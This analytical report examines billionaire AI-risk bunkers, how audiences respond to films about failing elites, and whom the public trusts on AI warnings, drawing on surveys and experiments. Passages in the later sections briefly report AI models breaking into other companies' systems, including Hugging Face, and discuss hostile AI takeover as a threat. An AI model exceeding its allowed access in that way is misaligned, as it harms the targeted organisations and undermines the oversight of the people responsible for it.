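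Real people have other motives. A billionaire who survived in a bunker would still lose friends, a company and most of a fortune, and many people care about strangers. People may also prepare for a disaster while trying to prevent it, as homeowners do when they buy both insurance and smoke alarms. Robert Dugger, a former hedge-fund partner, told Osnos that most of his wealthy acquaintances knew the only real answer was to fix the problem, so they gave a lot of money to good causes, but they also invested in ways to escape. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, was more critical, and when people at parties brought up their fear of angry mobs, he asked how much they had given to a homeless shelter.

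Rushkoff describes one project that could have protected both its investors and the people around them. J. C. Cole, a former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, wanted to build guarded farms near New York that would shelter anyone who invested $3 million and make the local food supply more secure. Nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote about it. Rushkoff concludes that most billionaire preppers would rather prepare alone, but they may have doubted that the farms would make money. To learn whether owning a shelter affects spending on prevention, researchers would need to compare shelter owners with similar non-owners, ideally before and after the owners build.

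A more direct reply in the case of AI is that no bunker would protect anyone from a hostile superhuman AI. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people in a bunker survive an asteroid by waiting for the dust to settle, but might have nothing habitable to come back to after an AI had remade the world for its own purposes. Bunkers also depend on stored supplies, spare parts and people to maintain them. Altman has drawn the same conclusion at least twice, telling The Atlantic that in the worst case "no gas mask is helping anyone" and Stern that none of his structures would help "if AGI goes wrong".

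If an executive believes that no refuge would protect them from an AI takeover, the refuge in the invented example would work 0% of the time and the safety measure would keep its full value to them. The complaint that escape plans weaken the motive to prevent a disaster would then apply less to AI takeover than to climate change, where rich people can buy homes on higher ground.

But A. Nobody's reply covers only an AI that is determined to kill everyone and able to do it. People could also use AI to start a pandemic, or fight a war over it, as Sutskever seems to have feared, and a remote house with a year's food might help its owner survive either. Rushkoff doubts even that, because sealed indoor gardens are easily contaminated and small islands depend on deliveries, but A. Nobody thinks the very rich could wait out most disasters other than AI. Which of them is right hardly matters to the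 question of motive, because an executive who trusts their bunker has the same reason to relax whether or not it would work.

Having nowhere to hide doesn't guarantee that anyone will slow down, either. Coxon blamed the fear of being overtaken by competitors, and that fear is just as strong without a bunker.

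## How audiences have responded to stories about failing or predatory elites

Readers of a story about a billionaire's bunker can blame the billionaire as well as fear the danger. Research on how people respond to stories about selfish or tyrannical elites has used stories about climate change, dictatorship and government conspiracies, not AI. In experiments, such stories have made people more willing to justify rebellion and to believe that their government would deceive them. It is much less clear whether they make people support action against a shared danger, because the main evidence comes from people who chose to watch one film.

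### *Don't Look Up* and support for climate action

In Adam McKay's satire *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers discover a comet that will hit Earth in about six months and cause a mass extinction. President Janie Orlean at first ignores them. She later sends a mission to deflect the comet, but calls it back because a technology billionaire wants to harvest the comet's minerals. His untested machines fail and the comet hits. The president, the billionaire and other powerful people escape by spaceship to another planet, where an animal kills the president soon after they arrive.

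*Don't Look Up* never mentions climate change, but McKay meant it as an allegory for it. *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, by Merry and Payne, reports on a survey of 2,045 Americans in April and May 2022, a few months after Netflix released the film. About 23% of the sample, or roughly 470 people, had seen it. Merry and Payne used three statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the film while I was watching it", to sort these viewers into groups with low, moderate and high absorption. Their earlier chapter in the *Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion* (Buckley, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) describes the survey more fully.

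Highly absorbed viewers were more worried about climate change than people who had not seen the film, more motivated to act, more supportive of government action, and more confident that they could help. But moderately absorbed viewers were less motivated than people who had not seen the film, and less confident that they could make a difference.

Merry and Payne suggest that a film has to absorb people very deeply before they stop arguing with it. That could explain why moderately absorbed viewers weren't more motivated than non-viewers, but it doesn't as easily explain why they were less motivated. Self-selection explains both results. If viewers who already cared about climate change found the film gripping and the others found it preachy, the most absorbed viewers would be more motivated than non-viewers and the less absorbed could be less motivated, even if the film changed nobody's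 mind. Viewers also rated their absorption from memory, often months after watching, so their current views on climate change may have influenced how absorbed they remembered being.

The chapter in Buckley and colleagues calls the survey an experiment, but nobody assigned people to watch the film. The main comparison is between non-viewers and viewers at each level of absorption. Comparing non-viewers with all viewers together would avoid the problem of sorting people by how much they liked the film, but the viewers would still have chosen to watch it.

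Republican viewers who were more absorbed in the story were also more likely to agree that the government should follow climate scientists' recommendations. Merry and Payne take this as a sign that a story can sometimes overcome partisanship. But they compared six political groups with strong Democrats on 11 questions, and about three of those 66 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance alone. Some of the groups were also tiny. Independents who leaned Democratic made up 1.8% of viewers, or fewer than ten people. The result for Republicans is somewhat more believable than the others because it appeared among strong, weak and leaning Republicans.

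### Why Republican viewers may have become less supportive

A second survey, with over 2,700 responses, had quite different results. Marshall and Lu reported them in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* for Potential Energy, a climate communication organisation. Support for immediate government action on climate was 1 point higher among Democrats who had watched the film, 9 points higher among independents, and 15 points lower among Republicans.

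Marshall and Lu say that viewers "became" more or less supportive, but they do not explain in their summary how they measured the change. If they compared viewers with non-viewers in the same party, self-selection could account for some or all of it. The most obvious kind of self-selection would work in the opposite direction, however. Republicans who choose a climate satire starring Leonardo DiCaprio probably care more about climate change than other Republicans do, so they would likely be more supportive of action even if the film had no effect. But Republicans who follow politics closely may have been more likely both to watch a much-discussed political film and to oppose climate policy.

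Chance could also explain part of the pattern. If Potential Energy's sample had the same mix of viewers as Merry and Payne's, it would have included about 170 Republicans and 160 independents who had seen the film. The margin of error on each comparison with non-viewers would be about 8 or 9 points. The gap among Republicans would be hard to dismiss as chance, the gap among independents would be borderline, and the one-point gap among Democrats could easily be chance.

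The two surveys could both be right about Republicans if the film annoyed most of those who saw it and impressed a few. Merry and Payne found that more absorbed Republican viewers agreed more with following scientists' advice than less absorbed ones, while Potential Energy's figure is an average for all Republican viewers. Republicans were also less absorbed on average than Democrats.

Much in *Don't Look Up* could annoy Republicans. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, noted that the crowds chanting "Don't Look Up" at the fictional president's rallies resemble those at Donald Trump's. A writer for C3 News Mag, a conservative outlet, objected to the ridicule and pointed out that two-thirds of Republicans believe human activity is changing the climate. A Republican who accepts the science could reasonably feel insulted by the film and like climate campaigners a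 little less as a result. Neither survey tested this explanation. Researchers could test it by showing randomly chosen Republicans a version of the story that gives no clue to the president's party.

### Scientists, billionaires and a passive public

*Don't Look Up* is about two kinds of elite: politicians and billionaires, who have power, and scientists, who have expertise. The World's *Climate fiction just got a huge boost of star power* (2022) quotes one view of the film's message, that people "listened to the voices of tech billionaires" instead of the scientists. The climate scientist Michael Mann told The World that promising to fix a problem later with technology provides "a convenient argument for delay".

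But the film also shows how easily a politician can turn resentment of elites against the people giving the warning. At a rally, President Orlean tells the crowd that the scientists are "looking down their noses at you". This persuades the astronomer Kate Dibiasky's own parents, who refuse to let her into the house and say they support the jobs the comet will create.

The film arguably looks down on the public too. Most of its ordinary people cheer for politicians, follow whatever is popular on social media and believe what they last heard. The activists whom Dibiasky joins barely affect the plot. The scientists keep presenting facts that people ignore, and hardly anyone tries to involve the public in deciding what to do. Real people often respond better in a crisis. In Germany, for example, trust in science rose early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

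If viewers believe the film's portrait of the public, those who already side with scientists may trust them more and their neighbours less. Viewers who recognise themselves in the crowd may conclude that scientists think they are stupid, and trust scientists less. Viewers may also decide that warnings never work.

The survey results are somewhat reassuring about that third worry. Highly absorbed viewers were no more likely than non-viewers to say that climate change is "an unstoppable process". They were also more supportive of climate policy, which Merry and Payne measured partly by asking whether the government should follow climate scientists' recommendations. That question doesn't quite measure trust, because someone can think scientists are right about the climate and still find them arrogant, and it doesn't measure what viewers thought of their fellow citizens.

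### *The Hunger Games* and justifying violence

Experiments provide better evidence that stories about predatory rulers can change opinions. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with about 1,000 people, mostly students. They used two popular young-adult series of novels and films. In *The Hunger Games*, a rich city called the Capitol rules poor districts and makes their children fight to the death on television. In *Divergent*, a society sorts everyone into five factions, and a girl who fits more than one of them has to hide it.

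In the first experiment, Jones and Paris randomly assigned 272 adults to one of the two stories or to no story. People who got a story read about 1,700 words from the opening of the novel and watched scenes from the films, which took around 18 minutes for *The Hunger Games*. All participants then rated how justifiable various actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust", from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable).

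| Average rating, without and with the story | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, *The Hunger Games* | 12 → 20 | 13 → 22 |
| Experiment 1, *Divergent* | 12 → 18 | 13 → 24 |
| Experiment 2, *The Hunger Games* | 24 → 31 | 22 → 31 |
| Experiment 3, *The Hunger Games* | 25 → 30 | 24 → 29 |

In Good Authority, Jones and Paris put the increase at about 8 points. When they pooled the results for *The Hunger Games* from all three experiments, the increase was 6 points for violent protest and 7 for armed rebellion. They used one-tailed tests, which check only for an increase and so make statistical significance easier to reach, but the pooled results would also pass the stricter two-tailed test. After the story, the average answer was still much closer to "never" than to "always".

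The second experiment tested whether violent images alone would have the same effect. A third group watched action scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are violent but don't depict tyranny, and their support for political violence did not rise significantly. Violent images alone therefore probably don't explain the effect. But viewers of *The Hunger Games* also said they were much more interested, inspired and upset than viewers of *Fast and Furious*, and those feelings, rather than the film's politics, could explain the difference. A moving story about something other than tyranny might have been a better comparison.

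In their third experiment, Jones and Paris had some students read and watch real news about protests against the government in Thailand. Students given *The Hunger Games* were more accepting of violence than the news group, which Jones and Paris presented as evidence that fiction can be more powerful than reality. However, the news group was slightly less accepting of violence than students who saw nothing, and the 5-point gaps between the *Hunger Games* group and students who saw nothing were not statistically significant. The third experiment therefore supports the main finding less strongly than the first two.

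Trust in politicians did not fall. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 39 among people given *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those given no story. Support for open political debate rose slightly, from 77 to 81. These results are compatible with the story making people keener on rebellion, because the question about violence was only about what is justified if a government is unjust. People can become more willing to approve of an uprising against a tyrant without thinking their own government is tyrannical.

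The effects may differ for other people or for the whole story. Only about 14% of the people in the pooled comparison were Republicans, and participants answered right after watching. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. The film clips ended with rebels blowing up a government dam. In the full trilogy, the leader of the rebellion turns out to be nearly as bad as the dictator, and the heroine kills her. People who finish the story may be less enthusiastic about revolution than people who see only the clips. Jones and Paris think dystopian fiction is very unlikely to make people go out and break things unless there are other causes, such as widespread grievances.

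Stories in which people fight back may also affect audiences differently from stories in which they can only lose. Middlebury notes that both extremist and non-extremist activists sometimes adopt stories of successful resistance as metaphors or slogans, while a story of doomed struggle can be great art without moving anyone to act. Thai activists used the three-fingered salute from *The Hunger Games* to protest against the military government that took power in 2014. *Don't Look Up* has no such victory, so the results for *The Hunger Games* are a poor guide to its effects.

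### How people with opposed politics find their own enemy in the same elite

The experiments do not show whom people had in mind when they justified rebellion. In *Capital or the Capitol?*, Hill (2018) investigated this question. She and her assistants interviewed 21 *Hunger Games* fans at a fan convention in Atlanta and at a nearby university, and she also read many comments on websites ranging from Jezebel to Breitbart.

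Fans on the left usually thought the Capitol stood for the rich, or for the United States exploiting poorer countries. Rachel, a teenager, said the story gave her "that 99% feel" and compared the rebels with the Occupy Wall Street movement. Kristen, a conservative student, thought instead of the Democrats, who she said "want you to be dependent on them". A commenter on the Hollywood Reporter's website judged the Capitol's residents to be "liberals for sure" from their clothes and manners.

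These readings did not always match people's own politics. Josh, a liberal, called the Capitol's rule the "fascism of the far left". Hill found that fans across the political spectrum feared creeping tyranny, believed that the state causes inequality, and were suspicious of the media, and that they mainly disagreed about who the tyrants were.

Hill explains this partly by the story's lack of detail about how its world came about. Most of the fans could not remember the origins of the Capitol's government, so they drew on other dystopias, school lessons or political news. The Capitol is also both extremely rich and in control of the state, so one reader can blame capitalism and another can blame big government, and both readings fit the plot. The interviewers asked fans directly about real-world politics, which may have prompted comparisons they would not otherwise have made. A sample of twenty-one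 fans is too small to show how common each view is, but it is enough to show that a popular story about elites need not push everyone toward the same party.

### Films about conspiracies by the powerful

In *Wag the Dog* (1997), a political fixer and a Hollywood producer invent a war to distract voters from a president's sex scandal. Mulligan and Habel (2013) tested the film's effect on viewers in an experiment reported in *The Implications of Fictional Media for Political Beliefs*. People who watched it were more likely than those who didn't to believe that the US government has fabricated a war for political gain and would do so in future, even though they knew the film was a comedy.

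Oliver Stone's *JFK* (1991) presents the Kennedy assassination as the work of several conspiracies. Kim and Cao (2016), in *The Impact of Exposure to Media Messages Promoting Government Conspiracy Theories*, cite a 1995 study by Butler, Koopman and Zimbardo as evidence that such a film can immediately make people less inclined to take part in politics. That study measured only intentions, so it cannot show whether anyone actually decided not to vote. If the result is right, a story about a powerful conspiracy can persuade people both that something is badly wrong and that there is little point in trying to fix it.

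Kim and Cao's own experiment followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 139 students to watch 15 minutes of a television documentary claiming that the government faked the Moon landings, or a documentary of the same length about the search for Atlantis. The Moon documentary raised belief in the hoax, and the effect lasted at least two weeks. Students whose belief rose because of it also tended to distrust the government more by then. However, Kim and Cao randomised only the video, so the link between believing in the hoax and distrusting the government is a correlation.

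Distrust seems to have grown in these studies, but not in the *Hunger Games* experiments. The most likely reason is that the Moon documentary accused the actual US government of lying, whereas the Capitol, the government in *The Hunger Games*, is imaginary. *Wag the Dog* fits this explanation, since its president is fictional but his office and country are real. The studies also differed in other ways, including how they measured trust, and a few small experiments cannot settle the question.

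Suspicion of the powerful can be rational. Kim and Cao point out that President Nixon did conspire to hide his part in the Watergate burglary. A film can lead people to a true belief or a false one in the same way, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by measuring only whether belief increased.

### What carries over to AI

The tendency of people with different politics to see their own enemies in the same elite probably carries over best to AI, because it has already happened there. After the warnings of September 2026, Senator Sanders wanted to restrain the AI companies, while President Trump attacked the people giving the warnings. AI executives are rich, have expert knowledge and deal with governments, so people have at least as many reasons to suspect them as to suspect the Capitol. A story about executives fleeing to bunkers could therefore anger people across the political spectrum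 without uniting them behind a policy.

Reports about Sam Altman's supplies or Mark Zuckerberg's shelter name real people, so they may affect trust more than a film about an invented company would. The studies of *Wag the Dog* and the Moon documentary suggest this, though neither involved a business.

The findings about political violence are harder to apply to AI. Alliance for Peacebuilding's *How does fiction shape politics* quotes Jones and Paris's definition of the genre they studied, in which the oppressor can be a government "or other controlling entity". That could include an AI company or an AI, but their survey question was only about unjust governments. People who dislike a company can also boycott it, sue it or ask the government to regulate it, so violence might seem less justified than it does against a dictator who has closed off every peaceful option.

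Republicans' reaction to *Don't Look Up* may not carry over to a film about AI either. The parties had fought about climate change for decades before the film, but they are less divided on whether AI could destroy humanity, as the Politico poll showed. An AI film that mocked neither party might not provoke the same hostility. One with a president who resembled Trump might help divide the parties over AI, as they were already divided over climate change.

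The roles in *Don't Look Up* also differ from those in AI. The film's astronomers have nothing to gain from the comet, and the billionaire who hopes to profit from it plays down the danger. In AI, some of the people who warn most loudly about the danger, such as Dario Amodei, also run the companies building it. A viewer who learned from the film to believe scientists and ignore technology billionaires would not know whether to believe them.

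Most importantly, none of these studies isolated the effect of elites saving themselves. The spaceship is a small part of *Don't Look Up*, and before it took off, viewers had also watched two hours of greed, cowardice and poor television coverage. An experiment could test the effect directly by giving randomly chosen adults one of four short articles about the same fictional AI executive. The executive would buy a shelter in one article and a holiday home at the same price in another. In the other two, the executive would buy the shelter either after hiding alarming test results or after publishing them and asking for regulation.

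Comparing the shelter with the holiday home would separate the effect of self-protection from resentment of wealth. Comparing the last two articles would show whether people object to the shelter itself or to leaving everyone else uninformed. The shelter might convince a reader both that the danger is real and that the executive can't be trusted, so the researchers would need to ask separately how likely readers think extinction is, how far they trust the executive, and whether they want independent testing of AI models.

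## Whom the public trusts when warned about AI

Most Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, and most distrust the leaders of AI companies, some of whom have warned of that threat. The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. At least 47% of adults must therefore have shared the concern while distrusting the leaders.

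### Expertise and honesty

A speaker's credibility depends on separate judgments of their expertise (whether they know enough to be right) and their honesty (whether they are saying what they believe). Someone might think Sam Altman understands AI very well but doubt that he is telling them everything. The same person might completely trust a neighbour to be sincere but not trust their knowledge of AI at all.

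In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, they attributed an argument about nuclear-powered submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students were more likely to adopt the view of a source they found credible, but this advantage had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because they remembered the argument better than who had made it. Later researchers found that this happens only under certain conditions. If it happens with warnings about AI, some people who dismiss an executive's warning may become more worried weeks later.

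People also consider what a speaker stands to gain. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded few people when he argued that courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. AI executives who warn about AI ought to benefit from the same effect, because they are inviting government regulation of their own companies. But they are also telling investors and customers that their products are extraordinarily powerful.

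Suppose that half of AI executives privately think the danger is serious, and that 40% of those say so in public. If warnings only cost a company money, perhaps 5% of the unworried executives would also give one, and 89% of the executives who warned would mean it. If warnings also attract investors, 30% of the unworried executives might give one, and only 57% of those who warned would mean it. In both cases, the sincere executives could still be wrong about the danger.

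Jacob Coxon's motives are easier to judge than Dario Amodei's, because Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to speak out while Amodei still runs the company. A private shelter is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation, because a shelter has many other uses.

### Trust in companies, governments and scientists

In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 3% of adults had a lot of trust in AI company leaders, while 21% had some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. Quinnipiac did not ask whether people doubted the leaders' competence or their motives, but other surveys suggest that doubts about motives are a large part of the distrust. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article for Time, Johnson (2026) wrote that most voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's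 five-country survey of June 2025, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

Americans trusted companies more when a pollster asked about governing AI. According to Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes new forms of AI governance, 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI well, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. The 50% is about twice Quinnipiac's figure for AI company leaders. Fathom asked earlier, and it asked about technology companies as a whole, including those whose phones and search engines people have used for years. People may also think better of a company than of its leader.

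The federal government also scored lower than AI companies in a Morning Consult (2026) survey of net trust, the percentage of respondents who trust a group to use AI responsibly minus the percentage who don't. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and news organisations −22. Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. Much of the distrust of AI companies may therefore be part of a wider distrust of institutions. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31% of Americans in the 2026 Bentley University and Gallup survey did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly.

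Many people want the government to regulate AI even though they don't trust it to do so well. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Yet CBS News found that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI. Democrats and independents mostly shared that doubt, while Republicans were divided, perhaps because their own party was in power. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier research mainly from North America and Europe, also found support for oversight alongside low to middling trust in those who would carry it out.

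University researchers appear to be the messengers the public trusts most on AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked whom people trusted most for guidance on the subject. AI researchers at universities came first, followed by international bodies and then AI researchers at nonprofits. The nonprofit category comes closest to measuring trust in safety organisations, but it would also cover many other groups. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, so it had an interest in the result.

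One in five adults trusted nobody on the subject. The share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects and 35% among people who had never used AI. A campaign trying to reach very concerned people through a respected spokesperson would therefore have no obvious candidate for almost a third of them. People who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do trusted the industry more than other respondents did, and trusted AI company executives and engineers about as much as nonprofit researchers.

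However, Americans view AI scientists less favorably than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues surveyed a national panel from 2023 to 2025 for *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* gives some of the scores.

| Average score out of 5 | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
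|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56–3.60 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the public's values | 2.67 | 3.19–3.22 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.85–2.93 | 2.99 |

*Higher scores are more favourable. Ranges cover different years.*

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference in overall ratings to the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. People who accept scientists' warnings about AI may therefore blame the profession that gave them. AI scientists are building the technology they warn about, unlike climate scientists, who study a danger that other people mostly created. The low scores are consistent with Bryson Gillette's ranking, because the public can trust AI researchers less than other scientists but more than anyone else who talks about AI.

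These views were not strongly partisan. Political ideology explained 2–7% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), who surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. They did find that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Both studies predate September 2026, when President Trump attacked the people giving the warnings.

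### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk, and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, each of whom could give more than one. If distrust of the messengers were the main obstacle to a warning, these respondents should have said so.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
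|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Rethink did not report distrust of the signatories as a theme, though it did report one theme that only two people raised, that AI has no physical body. Few people, if any, can therefore have mentioned distrust. The most common objection was partly to the statement's wording, which ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of those who objected named climate change as more urgent, and some of them may have supported measures to make AI safer.

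The result is weaker evidence about attitudes toward executives than it looks. Rethink asked about a sentence, not about the people who had signed it, and respondents who didn't know that Altman and Amodei had signed could hardly object to their motives. People also don't always know why they disagree with something, so a respondent who had heard that technology executives were exaggerating might have written only that AI would not cause extinction. And AI companies were far less familiar to the public in 2023 than they are now.

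### The charge that warnings are a sales pitch

Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends them to. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that a technology capable of ending civilisation sounds capable of almost anything else. Coxon had insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that they can still be good advertising even if the risks are real.

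That answer makes the charge hard to refute. But if a true warning would help sales as much as a false one, the boost to sales is no reason to think the warning is false. It is only a reason to give less weight to the executive's word and more to evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as the models' break-ins at other companies.

Serazio's own research provides some evidence against the charge. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If fear of extinction attracted ordinary customers, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. Investors may be more impressed by danger, but hostility from everyone else harms companies, and the public is already hostile. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five high-quality surveys and found that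 negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Other executives who profit from AI have played down the danger. In 2018, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction were good marketing, both men would have had reason to join in. A defender of the charge could reply that Amazon and Nvidia already had plenty of customers, while a start-up needed to seem important.

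Altman's record fits either view. He warned about AI in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, but in late 2023, when it had a hugely popular product, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. He may have changed his mind as the technology developed, or he may have played down the risk because alarm would hurt the business.

### Competitors and donors

Some critics think AI companies warn of danger to bring about regulation that would hold back their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, businesses turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument for years.

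The economics behind the accusation are sound. A safety audit that costs $10 million is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20% for a start-up with sales of $50 million. Legislators can remove most of this advantage by exempting small companies. But large AI companies have often resisted strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that they warn about extinction because they want regulation of any kind, though a company could oppose one bill and still hope to write the next in its own favour.

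Safety groups face a different accusation, that a few rich people fund their warnings. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has financed a large share of the work on catastrophic AI risk. In October 2023 Politico reported that it was also funding AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, both invested early in Anthropic, so some funders of the warnings also have a stake in a company that builds AI. But the institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would probably make that stake less valuable, so self-interest doesn't easily explain the proposal.

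Since 2025 the argument about money has moved into elections and the courts. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes what it sees as excessive AI regulation, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Trippenbach and colleagues compare the AI super PACs to the cryptocurrency industry's successful political lobbying. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and is separate from the polling company Public First.

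OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of those nonprofits, accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all.

Both sides have rich backers, so voters can't decide whom to trust by asking which side billionaires fund. Money affects which arguments people hear, and a donor who funds only research on extinction may leave other dangers understudied, but money doesn't determine whether an argument is right. It is more useful to ask whether a speaker would lose money by changing their mind. This question applies both to a researcher at a donor-funded safety group and to an engineer whose wealth is in OpenAI shares.

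### Experiments that change the messenger

Surveys of trust cannot show how much the speaker affects whether people believe a warning, because someone may distrust executives in general and still find a particular executive's warning convincing. The best test is to give randomly chosen groups of people the same warning from different speakers.

In April 2026, a team in China tested whether the source of a warning about AI affects how credible people find it and how much they fear AI. Each of the 635 adults in the experiment saw a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The post was attributed to a scientist, a government, an AI company, a traditional news outlet, a popular science commentator or an AI. The description published with the data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers the design but not the results. With only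 about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for changing the name on a post.

Another online experiment tested positive and negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The content affected support for regulation, but whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. Neither messenger has an obvious financial interest in AI, so the result is little evidence of how people respond to messages from executives.

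In focus groups, Engagious, a company that tests political messages, used dials to record how conservative and liberal men and women reacted as they listened to a script. In late July 2026, the script cited warnings from the executives Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the company replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Catastrophic risk then seemed much more plausible to participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident.

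An event may persuade people better than an executive does, since people can be alarmed by a break-in without trusting Altman. But this comparison can't establish that, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an open admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. The groups were also small, and participants were not randomly assigned to a script.

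No experiment seems to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about extinction when it comes from an executive, an academic, a former employee or a politician, or when they are told who funded it. Both experiments would be cheap to run. Disclosing the funder might matter most for nonprofits, because people who trust nonprofit researchers more than companies may assume the researchers have no rich backers.

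### How far experts and the public disagree

Trusting AI experts more would not necessarily make the public more afraid of AI, because experts tend to be more optimistic about it. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (The Next Web, 2026).

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts on 71 things AI might do within ten years, ranging from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and viewed them more favourably.

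The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. Perceived risk had about half as much weight as perceived benefit in the public's overall view of a development, and only a third as much in the experts' view. So even if both groups agreed exactly on how risky and useful a development was, the public would tend to like it less. More information about AI might not close that part of the gap, which reflects how much people mind a risk rather than how large they think it is. Still, both groups gave more weight to benefits than to risks, which is surprising given how negative the American polls are.

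A larger survey by University College London found similar optimism among more than 4,200 AI researchers around the world. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought they were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. Karanam, writing for the survey team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded that existential risk was not researchers' main worry. The survey dates from the summer of 2024, before models could carry out long tasks on their own and long before any broke into another company's systems.

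Experts who are optimistic about AI may still consider extinction possible. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, can reasonably expect AI to do more good than harm and still want a great deal of work on preventing a catastrophe. People who choose a career in AI were probably optimistic about it beforehand, and many will gain financially if it succeeds. Their optimism is therefore open to the same doubts about self-interest as the executives' warnings.

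Trippenbach and colleagues report that men and wealthier people were more positive about AI in the five-country survey, while women and people on lower incomes were more worried. They also cite research by the communications company Edelman in which wealthier people were more likely to trust institutions. They suggest that the two findings are connected because people for whom society works well see AI as another part of a system that serves them, while people with a grievance against that system see AI as one more thing imposed on them.

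Trust in institutions could plausibly make people more optimistic about AI, but the cited figures do not establish that it does. Rich people could like AI because they own shares in AI companies or because their jobs seem safer, and trust institutions for unrelated reasons. The link to trust would be more convincing if, among people with the same income, those who trusted institutions more were also more optimistic about AI.

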